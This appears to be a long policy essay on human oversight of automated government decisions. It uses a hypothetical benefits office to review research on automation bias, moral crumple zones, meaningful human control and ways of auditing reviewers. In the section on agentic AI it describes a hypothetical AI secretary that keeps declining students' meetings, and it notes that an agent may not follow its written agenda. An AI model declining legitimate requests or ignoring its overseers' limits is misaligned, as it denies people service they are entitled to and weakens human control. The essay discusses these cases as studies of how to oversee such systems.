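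Repeated public deliberation can change a technical rule. Tessler and colleagues open their follow-up with the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. After many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and others, its designers replaced the old formula with one that weighs ten factors. The process took 20 years. AI might shorten the time needed to collect and combine opinions, though it is unclear how much of the 20 years that took.

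### The case for guiding a decision without binding it

Revel and Pénigaud argue that governments should treat these outputs as "compasses", which show possible directions without fixing a route. Their main reason is that there is no single collective will for software to find. Each method produces a reasonable picture of what people want, and each picture depends on the designers' choices. In the example of the two groups of 80 and 20, a majority rule picks one statement and Polis picks the other, even though the votes are the same.

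On its own, that argument would also count against elections, whose results depend on the voting system and bind everyone. But the law fixes the rules of an election in advance, every adult citizen can normally vote, observers can check the count, and voters can later remove the winner. A Polis conversation includes only the people who turn up. Outsiders can repeat its arithmetic, but they would struggle to check why a language model predicted that Cara would rank one draft above another. If the resulting rule harms the warehouse worker, she can't vote anyone out.

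Higher stakes would also change how people behave. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that the Habermas Machine relies on people giving sincere opinions, and that repeat users may learn to manipulate it. Participants in a paid experiment about the voting age have little reason to lie, but a landlords' association might have a strong one if the output automatically became the income rule. Tessler and colleagues therefore treat each output as a proposal that people can criticise, amend or reject.

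Officials can ignore a compass. They can also use it to justify what they had already decided, a danger that Revel and Pénigaud recognise. The rigged map in the losers' consent experiment suggests that this could work well. An advisory process that had no effect on decisions would be the token participation that critics of consultation complain about.

A duty to respond would meet much of this objection. Before the consultation opened, the ministry would say which decision it was about and who would make it. Afterwards it would publish the votes, the drafts and the dissenting views, and ministers would have until a fixed date to accept each proposal or explain why they rejected it. Parliament could go further and give a citizens' panel the final say on the income rule. The panel's members should then read the final text and vote on it themselves, so that the rule's authority comes from their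 vote and the AI has only helped with the wording.

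## The case for controlling the institution instead of the reviewer

Even if a citizens' panel writes the income rule, someone has to make sure the benefits office's system applies it properly. The laws on automated decisions give much of that job to the last official to see a claim. Several legal scholars and social scientists think this is too much to ask of one person, who didn't choose the system or how many files to clear in a day. They would put the heaviest duties on the ministry, the managers and the supplier.

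### What Green found in 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, court rulings, guidance documents and manuals. All call for a person to oversee individual decisions, as a judge does when deciding whether to follow a risk score. Green sorted them by what that person is supposed to do.

| What the policies do | Number | Example | Green's objection |
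|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything |
| Stress that a person has discretion to disagree | 14 | New Jersey's courts say a risk score doesn't replace a judge's discretion | People often override the system when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | No policy defines the term precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

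Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research suggests they can't. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception and overrode many of an algorithm's errors. All this research is older than today's language models.

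Part of Green's argument doesn't depend on experiments. An agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin case. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score that changes no sentences is useless, because it can't improve any. The court's position is less contradictory than Green suggests, because a judge can weigh a score alongside other considerations, like a character reference. But the court also warned judges that the score might be inaccurate or biased. A judge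 who may use the score but must be wary of it still doesn't know how much weight to give it.

Green's other main criticism is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. He thinks a ministry that would trust its system only with frequent overrides should improve the system or stop using it. Green believes some systems, such as police facial recognition, should never have existed. Better reviewers wouldn't solve that problem and would only make it harder to argue for a ban.

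Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to a polluter's green advertising. They point out that the law can reward such claims. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission later withdrew, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave suppliers a reason to claim human involvement. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it.

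### Who takes the blame

In a car crash, the crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring than to flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors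 could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. But she objects that control has moved to the machine while responsibility has stayed with the pilot, who is still "directly responsible" for the aircraft under US regulations.

Detroit police arrested a Black man in 2020 because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the software was wrong about 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put such a tool into use. When the city settled the man's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to department-wide remedies, barring arrests based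 on a match alone and auditing past cases.

The official who approves the warehouse worker's refusal could easily take the blame for a failure she had little control over. The computer log records her name and the time she clicked, but not that her manager gave her 200 files that day.

Moving responsibility up to the institution risks spreading blame so widely that nobody answers for anything. Elish discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, but so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to say who was at fault. With individual review, a claimant can at least question a named official. Critics of individual review therefore need a named person at the top as well, such as the director who signed the decision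 to buy the system.

### Nine jobs for one person

The instruction to "put a human in the loop" also doesn't specify the human's role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles. The right-hand column shows what each might require at the benefits office.

| Role | Purpose | What the office would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | The full file and time to read it |
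| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A stop button and regular practice at deciding claims by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A record of which payment counted |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant with respect | A conversation with her |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Real power over the result |
| Stand-in | Show that human values played a part | Evidence that the person affects decisions |
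| Friction | Slow the process down | A lower daily target |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A post in the budget |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Training in how to explain it |

One person can have several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. Suppose the office wants the official to correct errors and also to take the blame for them. If she overrides a refusal and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is hers alone, but if she approves a wrong refusal, she can say that she followed the system, so she has a reason not to correct anything. Asking her to give reasons can have a similar effect, because someone who spends all day writing letters in defence of the system's refusals may stop looking for the bad ones. And an official who is meant to slow decisions down will fail if her manager promotes whoever clears the most files.

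Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person because people are strong in that area. But the combination creates new problems, such as a clumsy handover or a confusing screen. The three lawyers disagree about how far to trust machines and take no side on whether to automate, but they agree that regulators should set rules for the person and the machine as one system. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of how to do this.

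### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Green wants the evidence to come from experiments on people working with the algorithm, first with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring after launch, for instance by checking whether officials override the system more often for one ethnic group than another.

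An elected body or the public would then have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the City Council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. National agencies could publish their plans, take comments and respond to them, as American agencies already do with new regulations.

The report would also have to specify how much discretion the decision needs. If it needs little and the algorithm has tested well, Green would let the algorithm do most or all of the work, and warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If it needs a lot and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have people decide alone. In the warehouse worker's claim, adding up her income takes little discretion once the rule is clear, but deciding whether her back injury prevents her from working takes a great deal.

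In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) supports such tests but doubts that they can settle every question. People readily agree that a medical system should avoid deaths, but they agree less about what makes a refusal fair, so a report full of percentages could give a false impression of certainty.

Laux borrows an idea from democratic theory, that people can trust a government more when its institutions assume officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Elections, courts and juries all work partly in this way. Laux applies the idea to those who oversee AI, including auditors and appeal bodies as well as the officials who handle each case, and derives six principles:

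- Agencies justify the system and show that its overseers are competent.
- Auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on repeat business from the company they inspect.
- Groups make important decisions, because one person is easier to corrupt or mislead.
- No single oversight body holds too much power.
- People can challenge failures of oversight through complaints, appeals and the courts.
- The public can see how oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

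These principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who moves on after two years takes her knowledge of the system with her. Groups can also reinforce their members' mistakes, and Laux thinks two people are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgments. This may limit the value of the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more than their competence, and nobody has tested the whole set in a working agency. Laux also says that distrust of overseers does not justify removing human control.

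### When checking means doing the work again

Language models have given the critics another argument. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, compare these models with older police tools built for one task. An older tool might produce a risk score with a known error rate, and an officer would add information the tool lacked, such as a recent threat, without having to repeat the calculation.

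A language model can write the whole analysis. Suppose it is given 80 pages of medical evidence and writes that nothing in them suggests the worker is unfit for work. The official can check this only by reading the 80 pages herself, and then the office has saved almost no time. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can't have the full productivity gain and the full safety of human judgment at once.

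They judge the older tools too favorably. Much of Green's evidence of bad overrides comes from simple risk scores, where the officer's task was supposed to be manageable.

The dilemma is also weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check 83 and 97 in seconds. Some benefit decisions are like this. If the system proposes a refusal because of one deposit, and the screen links to that line of the bank statement, the official can see that it says "holiday pay" without going through the rest of the file. If such a check took five minutes instead of the 20 needed for a full review, the 200,000 refusals would need about ten officials instead of 40.

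This works only for statements about what is in the file. To discover that the model left out a letter from the worker's surgeon, the official would have to read the whole file. A good refusal screen could therefore speed up the income check but leave the medical check as slow as before. Even with the income check, the official has confirmed only the reason the system gave her, and she could miss a different fact that would have changed the result.

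Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers can measure how it behaves in particular police tasks. They would give an independent body the power to approve each use, require new tests when a model changes, and suspend approval. They argue that no agreed standard exists for judging open-ended text, which would also be a problem for Green's tests. The problem is smaller for a benefits office than they suggest, because even though a summary may have no single correct version, the office can compare the system's awards and refusals with those of experienced officials who have read the whole file.

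### The person an audit can miss

Defenders of individual review can reply that an audit comes too late to help the warehouse worker pay rent, and that it can miss small groups. If 40 people a year lose their benefit because the system counts refunded tool deposits as income, a random check of 2,000 refusals has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. The office could search for such cases, but only if someone already suspects the problem. Appeals don't solve these problems either, as Green himself accepts.

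The critics can answer that a hurried official would probably miss these cases too. Which approach helps more people depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Spending one minute on each of the 200,000 refusals takes about 3,300 hours. The same time would allow 10,000 careful reviews of 20 minutes each, covering 5% of refusals. If 6,000 refusals are wrong and the careful reviewers miss nothing, they would find about 300 errors. Hurried officials who catch one error in ten would find 600.

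But suppose 1,500 of the 6,000 wrongful refusals come from misread holiday pay. The careful reviewers would see about 75 of those, enough to reveal the fault, and the office could then find and repay all 1,500 people. The reviewers would also find 225 other errors in their sample, bringing the number of people helped to about 1,725. The hurried officials would override about 150 of the holiday pay refusals, which could expose the same fault, but only if they recorded their reasons and somebody read the records.

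## What makes human control meaningful in practice

The phrase "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, as Liu and Xu point out, and people who use it often want different things. A ministry could use it to describe either a hurried check of every refusal or a careful check of a sample.

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic lists five purposes that such control can serve: preventing mistakes, making someone responsible, respecting human dignity, giving affected people a say, and keeping public trust in the institution. Each calls for a different arrangement. To prevent mistakes, the benefits office should put people where tests show they prevent the most, which may be far from the stage where individual claims are decided. If dignity requires a human being to refuse the warehouse worker's claim, a person has to make the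 final decision, even if that adds mistakes. Keeping public trust might require only the appearance of control, a possibility Davidovic describes but does not endorse.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which depends on a person's position in the decision process. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can mean that the process is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

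Tracking, their first condition, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. This condition also covers what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. Their example is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

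The benefits office can look for the same fault by making two copies of the warehouse worker's file. In one, the deposit is wages from a job she still has, and in the other, it is the same amount in holiday pay from a job that has ended. The system should refuse the first claim and award the second. If it refuses both, it is responding to any money from an employer, although the limit is meant to test whether she has a regular income to live on.

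The relevant reasons can be those of designers, policymakers or legislators rather than the official on duty, so a system can be under control even if it ignores that official's private view of who deserves help. Control can also serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore to blame.

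The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who both can understand what it does and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the system misreads payments from former employers but assume the office will catch the errors. The office's director accepts responsibility for every refusal but believes the system reads payments perfectly. Tracing fails because nobody both knows about the fault and accepts responsibility for its effects. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that an organisation can't fix this by arbitrarily naming someone. The person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

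A fully automated office could in principle meet both conditions. Its system would change its decisions whenever the relevant facts or rules changed, and the office would give it only claims it could handle, just as a city might give driverless cars their own lanes. The office's director would know the system's faults, have the power to stop it and answer for the results. The warehouse worker's award could then go out without anyone seeing her file. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* similarly describes the theory as one in which control depends mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on anyone operating it directly.

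Article 36 would not call this control, because it wants an informed person to take a positive action each time. Darapaneni and colleagues also take a stricter view of tracking, under which a system fails the condition if it runs by itself and allows intervention only in extreme cases. The original condition has no such rule, since a system could follow people's reasons closely without needing much intervention. But the stricter reading is a useful warning, because Parliament may change the income rule or a new kind of payment may appear, and an office that can alter its system only after a scandal will gradually lose control of it.

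A deeper problem, Kozlovski argues, is that reasons don't always favour one answer. Suppose the office has one retraining place and two applicants. One is poorer, and the other is more likely to find work. Reasonable officials could choose either. If a system picks the second applicant, nobody can justify the choice by the balance of reasons, because the reasons don't clearly favour either applicant. People would have to settle such cases in advance or decide each one themselves.

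### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a particular person's oversight is effective, a word they treat as equivalent to "meaningful". They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that the person needs four things:

- Causal power: she can change the result. An override button that the payment system ignores is only a "pseudo-option".
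- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the claim and the system to see that something may be wrong and what would put it right.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions. An official who sees only a monthly total is therefore not responsible for missing the holiday pay. Overseers seem to notice when they lack what responsibility requires. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the drone's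 crash than those with a meaningful choice.

The two theories can give different results for the same office. A minister who deliberately sets the system to refuse as many people as possible may well meet the tracking and tracing conditions, but lacks fitting intentions. The well-informed director of the automated office could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for a fault that shows up in the refusal rate, but not for a single misread payment, which the director never sees.

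*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) combines oversight of single cases with oversight of the whole system. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework has at least three layers. In real-time oversight, an official corrects the worker's entry before the refusal goes out. In systemic oversight, an analyst notices that many overrides involve payments from former employers and has the system retrained. In compliance oversight, someone with legal authority can require the retraining.

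Gaube and colleagues also divide the knowledge a reviewer needs into three parts, which helps locate a failure. The bank statement may be missing from the screen. It may be on the screen but list "holiday pay" on line 40 of 60, where a tired official won't notice it. Or she may notice the words but not know that the rule excludes such payments. More training would help with the third problem but not the first.

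The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example had two official overseers, and the exercise showed that each might leave the oversight to the other. The researchers tested whether the template was usable but did not test whether it prevented harm.

### Six working requirements

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) builds on the four conditions but places most of the responsibility on the organisation. Its advice amounts to six requirements that an office can budget for.

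| Requirement | What the benefits office provides | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 minutes for a full file | Compare the median review time with what a careful reviewer needs |
| Authority | Overrides that take effect without a manager's consent | Follow a sample of overrides through to payment |
| Expertise | Training on the system's real failures, and practice at deciding claims unaided | Set test files with known answers |
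| Interface | The evidence behind each proposal, and how uncertain the system is | Look for documents missing from the reviewer's screen |
| Workload | A daily number of files that leaves room for hard cases | Compare accuracy early and late in the day |
| Protection for dissent | No penalty for overriding the system | Compare the appraisals of officials who override often and rarely |

Advisers in Poland's job centres had formal authority to override an algorithm but little support for using it. Between 2014 and 2019, the algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from their superiors.

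Targets can undo the other five requirements. EDPS reports that many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without a proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices. A better screen would have changed little. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad decision stand if they doubt they can justify the override. The office still needs to know why officials disagree with the system, so it could ask for a one-line reason for every decision, which would make approving no easier than overriding.

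Workload also affects how people review. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and recorded people's experiences, but not how many errors they caught. Selective checking would fall short of the UK regulator's draft guidance on meaningful involvement.

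### How to measure oversight

An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button and that the official attended a course. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of tests, from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. Experiments give better evidence but take expertise to run. An ordinary office can make several simpler measurements.

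Airports already test screeners with software that inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. The benefits office could similarly put invented claims with known faults into an official's queue and cancel them before any letter went out. It would need many such claims to measure her catch rate precisely. If she catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78% (at the 95% confidence level). If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. The faults should also vary, because an official who sees a planted holiday pay error every week will learn to look only for holiday pay errors.

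The time spent on each case can show that reviews are inadequate. If a careful reviewer needs 20 minutes and the median is 40 seconds, most approvals are formalities. But a file that stays open for 20 minutes doesn't prove that the review was thorough, because the reviewer may have been on a phone call.

Override rates are easy to collect but can be misread. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers the oversight of AI that writes and tests software, compares them with the system's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a system that is sometimes wrong isn't really reviewing it. But even when the two rates match, the reviewer may be overriding the wrong decisions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed benefit refusals are wrong and an official overrides 30. If she chose them at random, she would correct about one error and award the benefit to about 29 people who don't qualify.

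An outside audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Nobody can tell whether 95% is too high without knowing how often VioGén was wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining such figures with the reasons for each correction and a close review of individual cases.

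The most informative way to test human control is to record the official's own decision before she sees the AI's. For example, in 100 files where the system wrongly proposes a refusal, she might first decide to award the benefit in 80 but keep to that decision in only 50 after seeing the proposals. She had the evidence and skill to get all 80 right, so the 30 decisions she changed are a direct measure of automation bias. The office should also count the files in which a correct proposal led her to correct a mistake.

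When officials record their own decision before seeing the system's answer, a case takes as long as it would without AI. Doing this for every refusal would need as many officials as a full review, but doing it for a random 5% of refusals would need only two. Sterz and colleagues note that having people think about a case first seems to weaken the influence of the system's answer, although people then like the system less.

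The office should also test its stop button. It issues about 800 refusals each working day, so if a practice halt takes two days, a real fault could affect 1,600 people after someone notices it.

### An audit of two reviewers

Ruth and Nadia are imaginary officials with the same job title. Both approve or override refusals that an AI system proposes, and 3% of those refusals are wrong.

| What the auditor finds | Ruth | Nadia |
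|---|---|---|
| Override button and training certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Files a day | 200 | 20 |
| Evidence on screen | A monthly income total | The bank statement, with the deciding deposit marked |
| What an override requires | A two-page report and a manager's consent | A one-line reason, as for an approval |
| Overrides per 1,000 refusals | 1 | 35 |
| Planted errors caught | 1 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

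A checklist that covered only the first row would pass them both. When the warehouse worker's claim arrives, Ruth sees an income above the limit and approves the refusal. She has no reason to suspect a mistake, and if she did, writing the report would put her behind on her target. Her power is only formal, and by Sterz and colleagues' account she isn't morally responsible for the refusal, but the manager who designed her job may be. Nadia sees "holiday pay" beside the marked deposit and awards the benefit.

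Nadia's control is effective but imperfect. If she catches real errors as often as planted ones, she corrects about 25 of the 30 wrong refusals in every 1,000 cases. She overrides 35, so about ten of her overrides would be mistakes, though the auditor could confirm this only by reopening the files. She also costs more, because the office needs ten officials like her to handle Ruth's daily caseload. Most of the difference between the two women probably comes from how their jobs are set up and would remain if they swapped places.

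If an office can't afford Nadia, Ruth isn't necessarily the next best option. A well-tested automatic system, with a director who knows its faults and can halt it, could come closer to meeting the tracking and tracing conditions than a system whose errors everyone expects Ruth to catch.

### When the system is an agent

An AI agent can take dozens of steps on a single claim. If Nadia approved every step, she would be doing much of the work herself. If she looked only at monthly totals, she might not discover a harmful pattern until it had hurt people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that oversight therefore has to begin before the agents act.

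In one hypothetical example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each time it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The secretary has responded to the immediate reasons for declining but missed a more distant reason, the professor's commitment to her students. No single refusal would have revealed the problem. A benefits agent could make the same mistake by giving every claimant ten days to reply to its letters. The limit is reasonable, but claimants in hospital would regularly miss it.

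Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. For the benefits agent, it might include:

- purposes: decide claims correctly, and treat a wrongful refusal as worse than a delay
- limits on authority: the agent may write to employers but may not stop a payment
- wider considerations: illness should not count against someone who replies late
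- triggers for handing over: an official takes any claim that the agent would refuse.

Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The last item keeps Nadia's approval where it matters most.

Several of the working requirements change as a result. The overseer needs time before and after the agent's work, as well as during it. She needs the authority to set the agent's limits and reverse its actions, because stopping the agent doesn't recall letters it has already sent. She also needs the expertise to foresee what the agent might do with an instruction. The interface has to show each step and what it relied on, since a payment misread at step two can affect every later step. The office should therefore plant errors in early steps and check whether anyone finds them. Protection for dissent remains as important as before.

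Agents also become less reliable as the chain of steps gets longer. If each step is 99% reliable and nobody corrects mistakes, an agent completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but fifty steps only about 60% of the time. Most organisations seem to keep the chains short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 1,000,000 claims a year, that gap would mean 96,000 extra reviews, so an office choosing an agent should consider how much checking it needs as well as how accurate it is.

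Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than results from a trial, and they acknowledge that a written agenda can create an illusion of control. The agenda constrains the agent only if the agent follows it or other software blocks what it forbids. The office can test this by changing one instruction, such as the ten-day limit, and checking whether the agent's handling of invented claims changes to match.

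## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

The imaginary reviewer Nadia caught 41 of the 50 planted errors. Real reviewers may catch far fewer, and they sometimes reverse correct decisions. Suppose officials review all 1,000,000 of the benefits office's decisions. If they catch 30% of the system's 30,000 errors, they fix 9,000 decisions. If they also wrongly reverse 1% of the 970,000 correct decisions, they introduce 9,700 new errors. The office would then have paid for a million reviews and ended up with 700 more errors than the system would have made alone.

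### What would tip the balance

The system makes about 32 correct decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces the number of mistakes only if officials catch errors at more than 32 times the rate at which they spoil correct decisions. Officials who spoil 1% of the correct decisions have to catch just over 32% of the errors to offset the mistakes they introduce. If they catch 30% of the errors but spoil only 0.5% of the correct decisions, they fix 9,000 decisions and spoil 4,850, so review reduces the total number of mistakes.

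Review is harder to justify when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that officials could wrongly change. In the table, officials catch 30% of the system's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions, whatever the system's accuracy.

| System's error rate | Decisions fixed | Decisions spoiled | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
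| 10% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 21,000 fewer mistakes |
| 3% | 9,000 | 9,700 | 700 more mistakes |
| 1% | 3,000 | 9,900 | 6,900 more mistakes |

The office can also choose which decisions its officials review. If the system is wrong equally often about awards and refusals, reviewing all 800,000 awards would turn 7,760 correct awards into wrongful refusals. Reviewing only the 200,000 refusals would correct 1,800 wrongful refusals and give 1,940 people money they don't qualify for. That would add 140 mistakes overall, but most people would accept it because wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful awards.

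Another option is to send officials only the doubtful cases. If the system could pick out 100,000 decisions that contained half of its errors, the same officials would correct 4,500 errors and introduce 850 new ones. This depends on the system being able to flag the decisions it is likely to get wrong. If it misread holiday pay but assigned high confidence to the result, it wouldn't send the warehouse worker's claim to an official.

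### The Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in a study with 1,411 people who work in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In a separate game, the applicants received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

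The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more money. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

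The professionals followed the advice about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice. Even this weak influence changed the results. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. Those advised by a fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by a generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

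Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. The Commission has summarised the result in two ways, both consistent with a figure of 55%. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) emphasises that overseers largely ignored the advice, and its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair.

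The experiment shows that oversight can fail to stop discrimination, but it provides less evidence about whether reviewers catch wrong predictions. The generic models were about 92% accurate and the fair ones about 85%, though the researchers had no separate data to confirm those figures. A professional who rejected the generic advice on principle could therefore expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Benefits officials have legal duties that players of an online game don't, but officials with daily targets face the same conflict.

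### The Dutch experiments

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied decisions about teachers. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second study, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

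They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The Netherlands had just been through its childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which may explain the absence of selective adherence. If so, officials might perform less well as memory of the scandal fades.

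Comparing an algorithm with a human expert tests whether people trust machines more than they trust people. A reviewer who accepts bad advice from anybody would show no difference, but would approve the warehouse worker's refusal even with "holiday pay" on the screen. Evidence from aviation is less reassuring. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors more than half the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information to notice the fault.

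### Why the two failures need different remedies

Officials may rely too little on their own judgement, which is automation bias, or they may use it to follow the system's advice selectively, to the disadvantage of some claimants. The usual statistics can hide the second problem. Suppose an office's system refuses 100,000 people from each of two ethnic groups, and 3,000 of the refusals in each group are wrong. Officials override 5,000 refusals in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The overall override rate is 3%, the same as the system's error rate, so a manager who looks only at the total would miss the difference between the groups.

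The remedies for automation bias are meant to get the official to think for herself. The office can give her more time, show her the deciding evidence or ask for her own decision before she sees the proposal. If she is prejudiced, each of these lets her prejudice influence the decision more. Telling her to be more sceptical of the system could also backfire, because she may become sceptical only of the proposals she already disliked.

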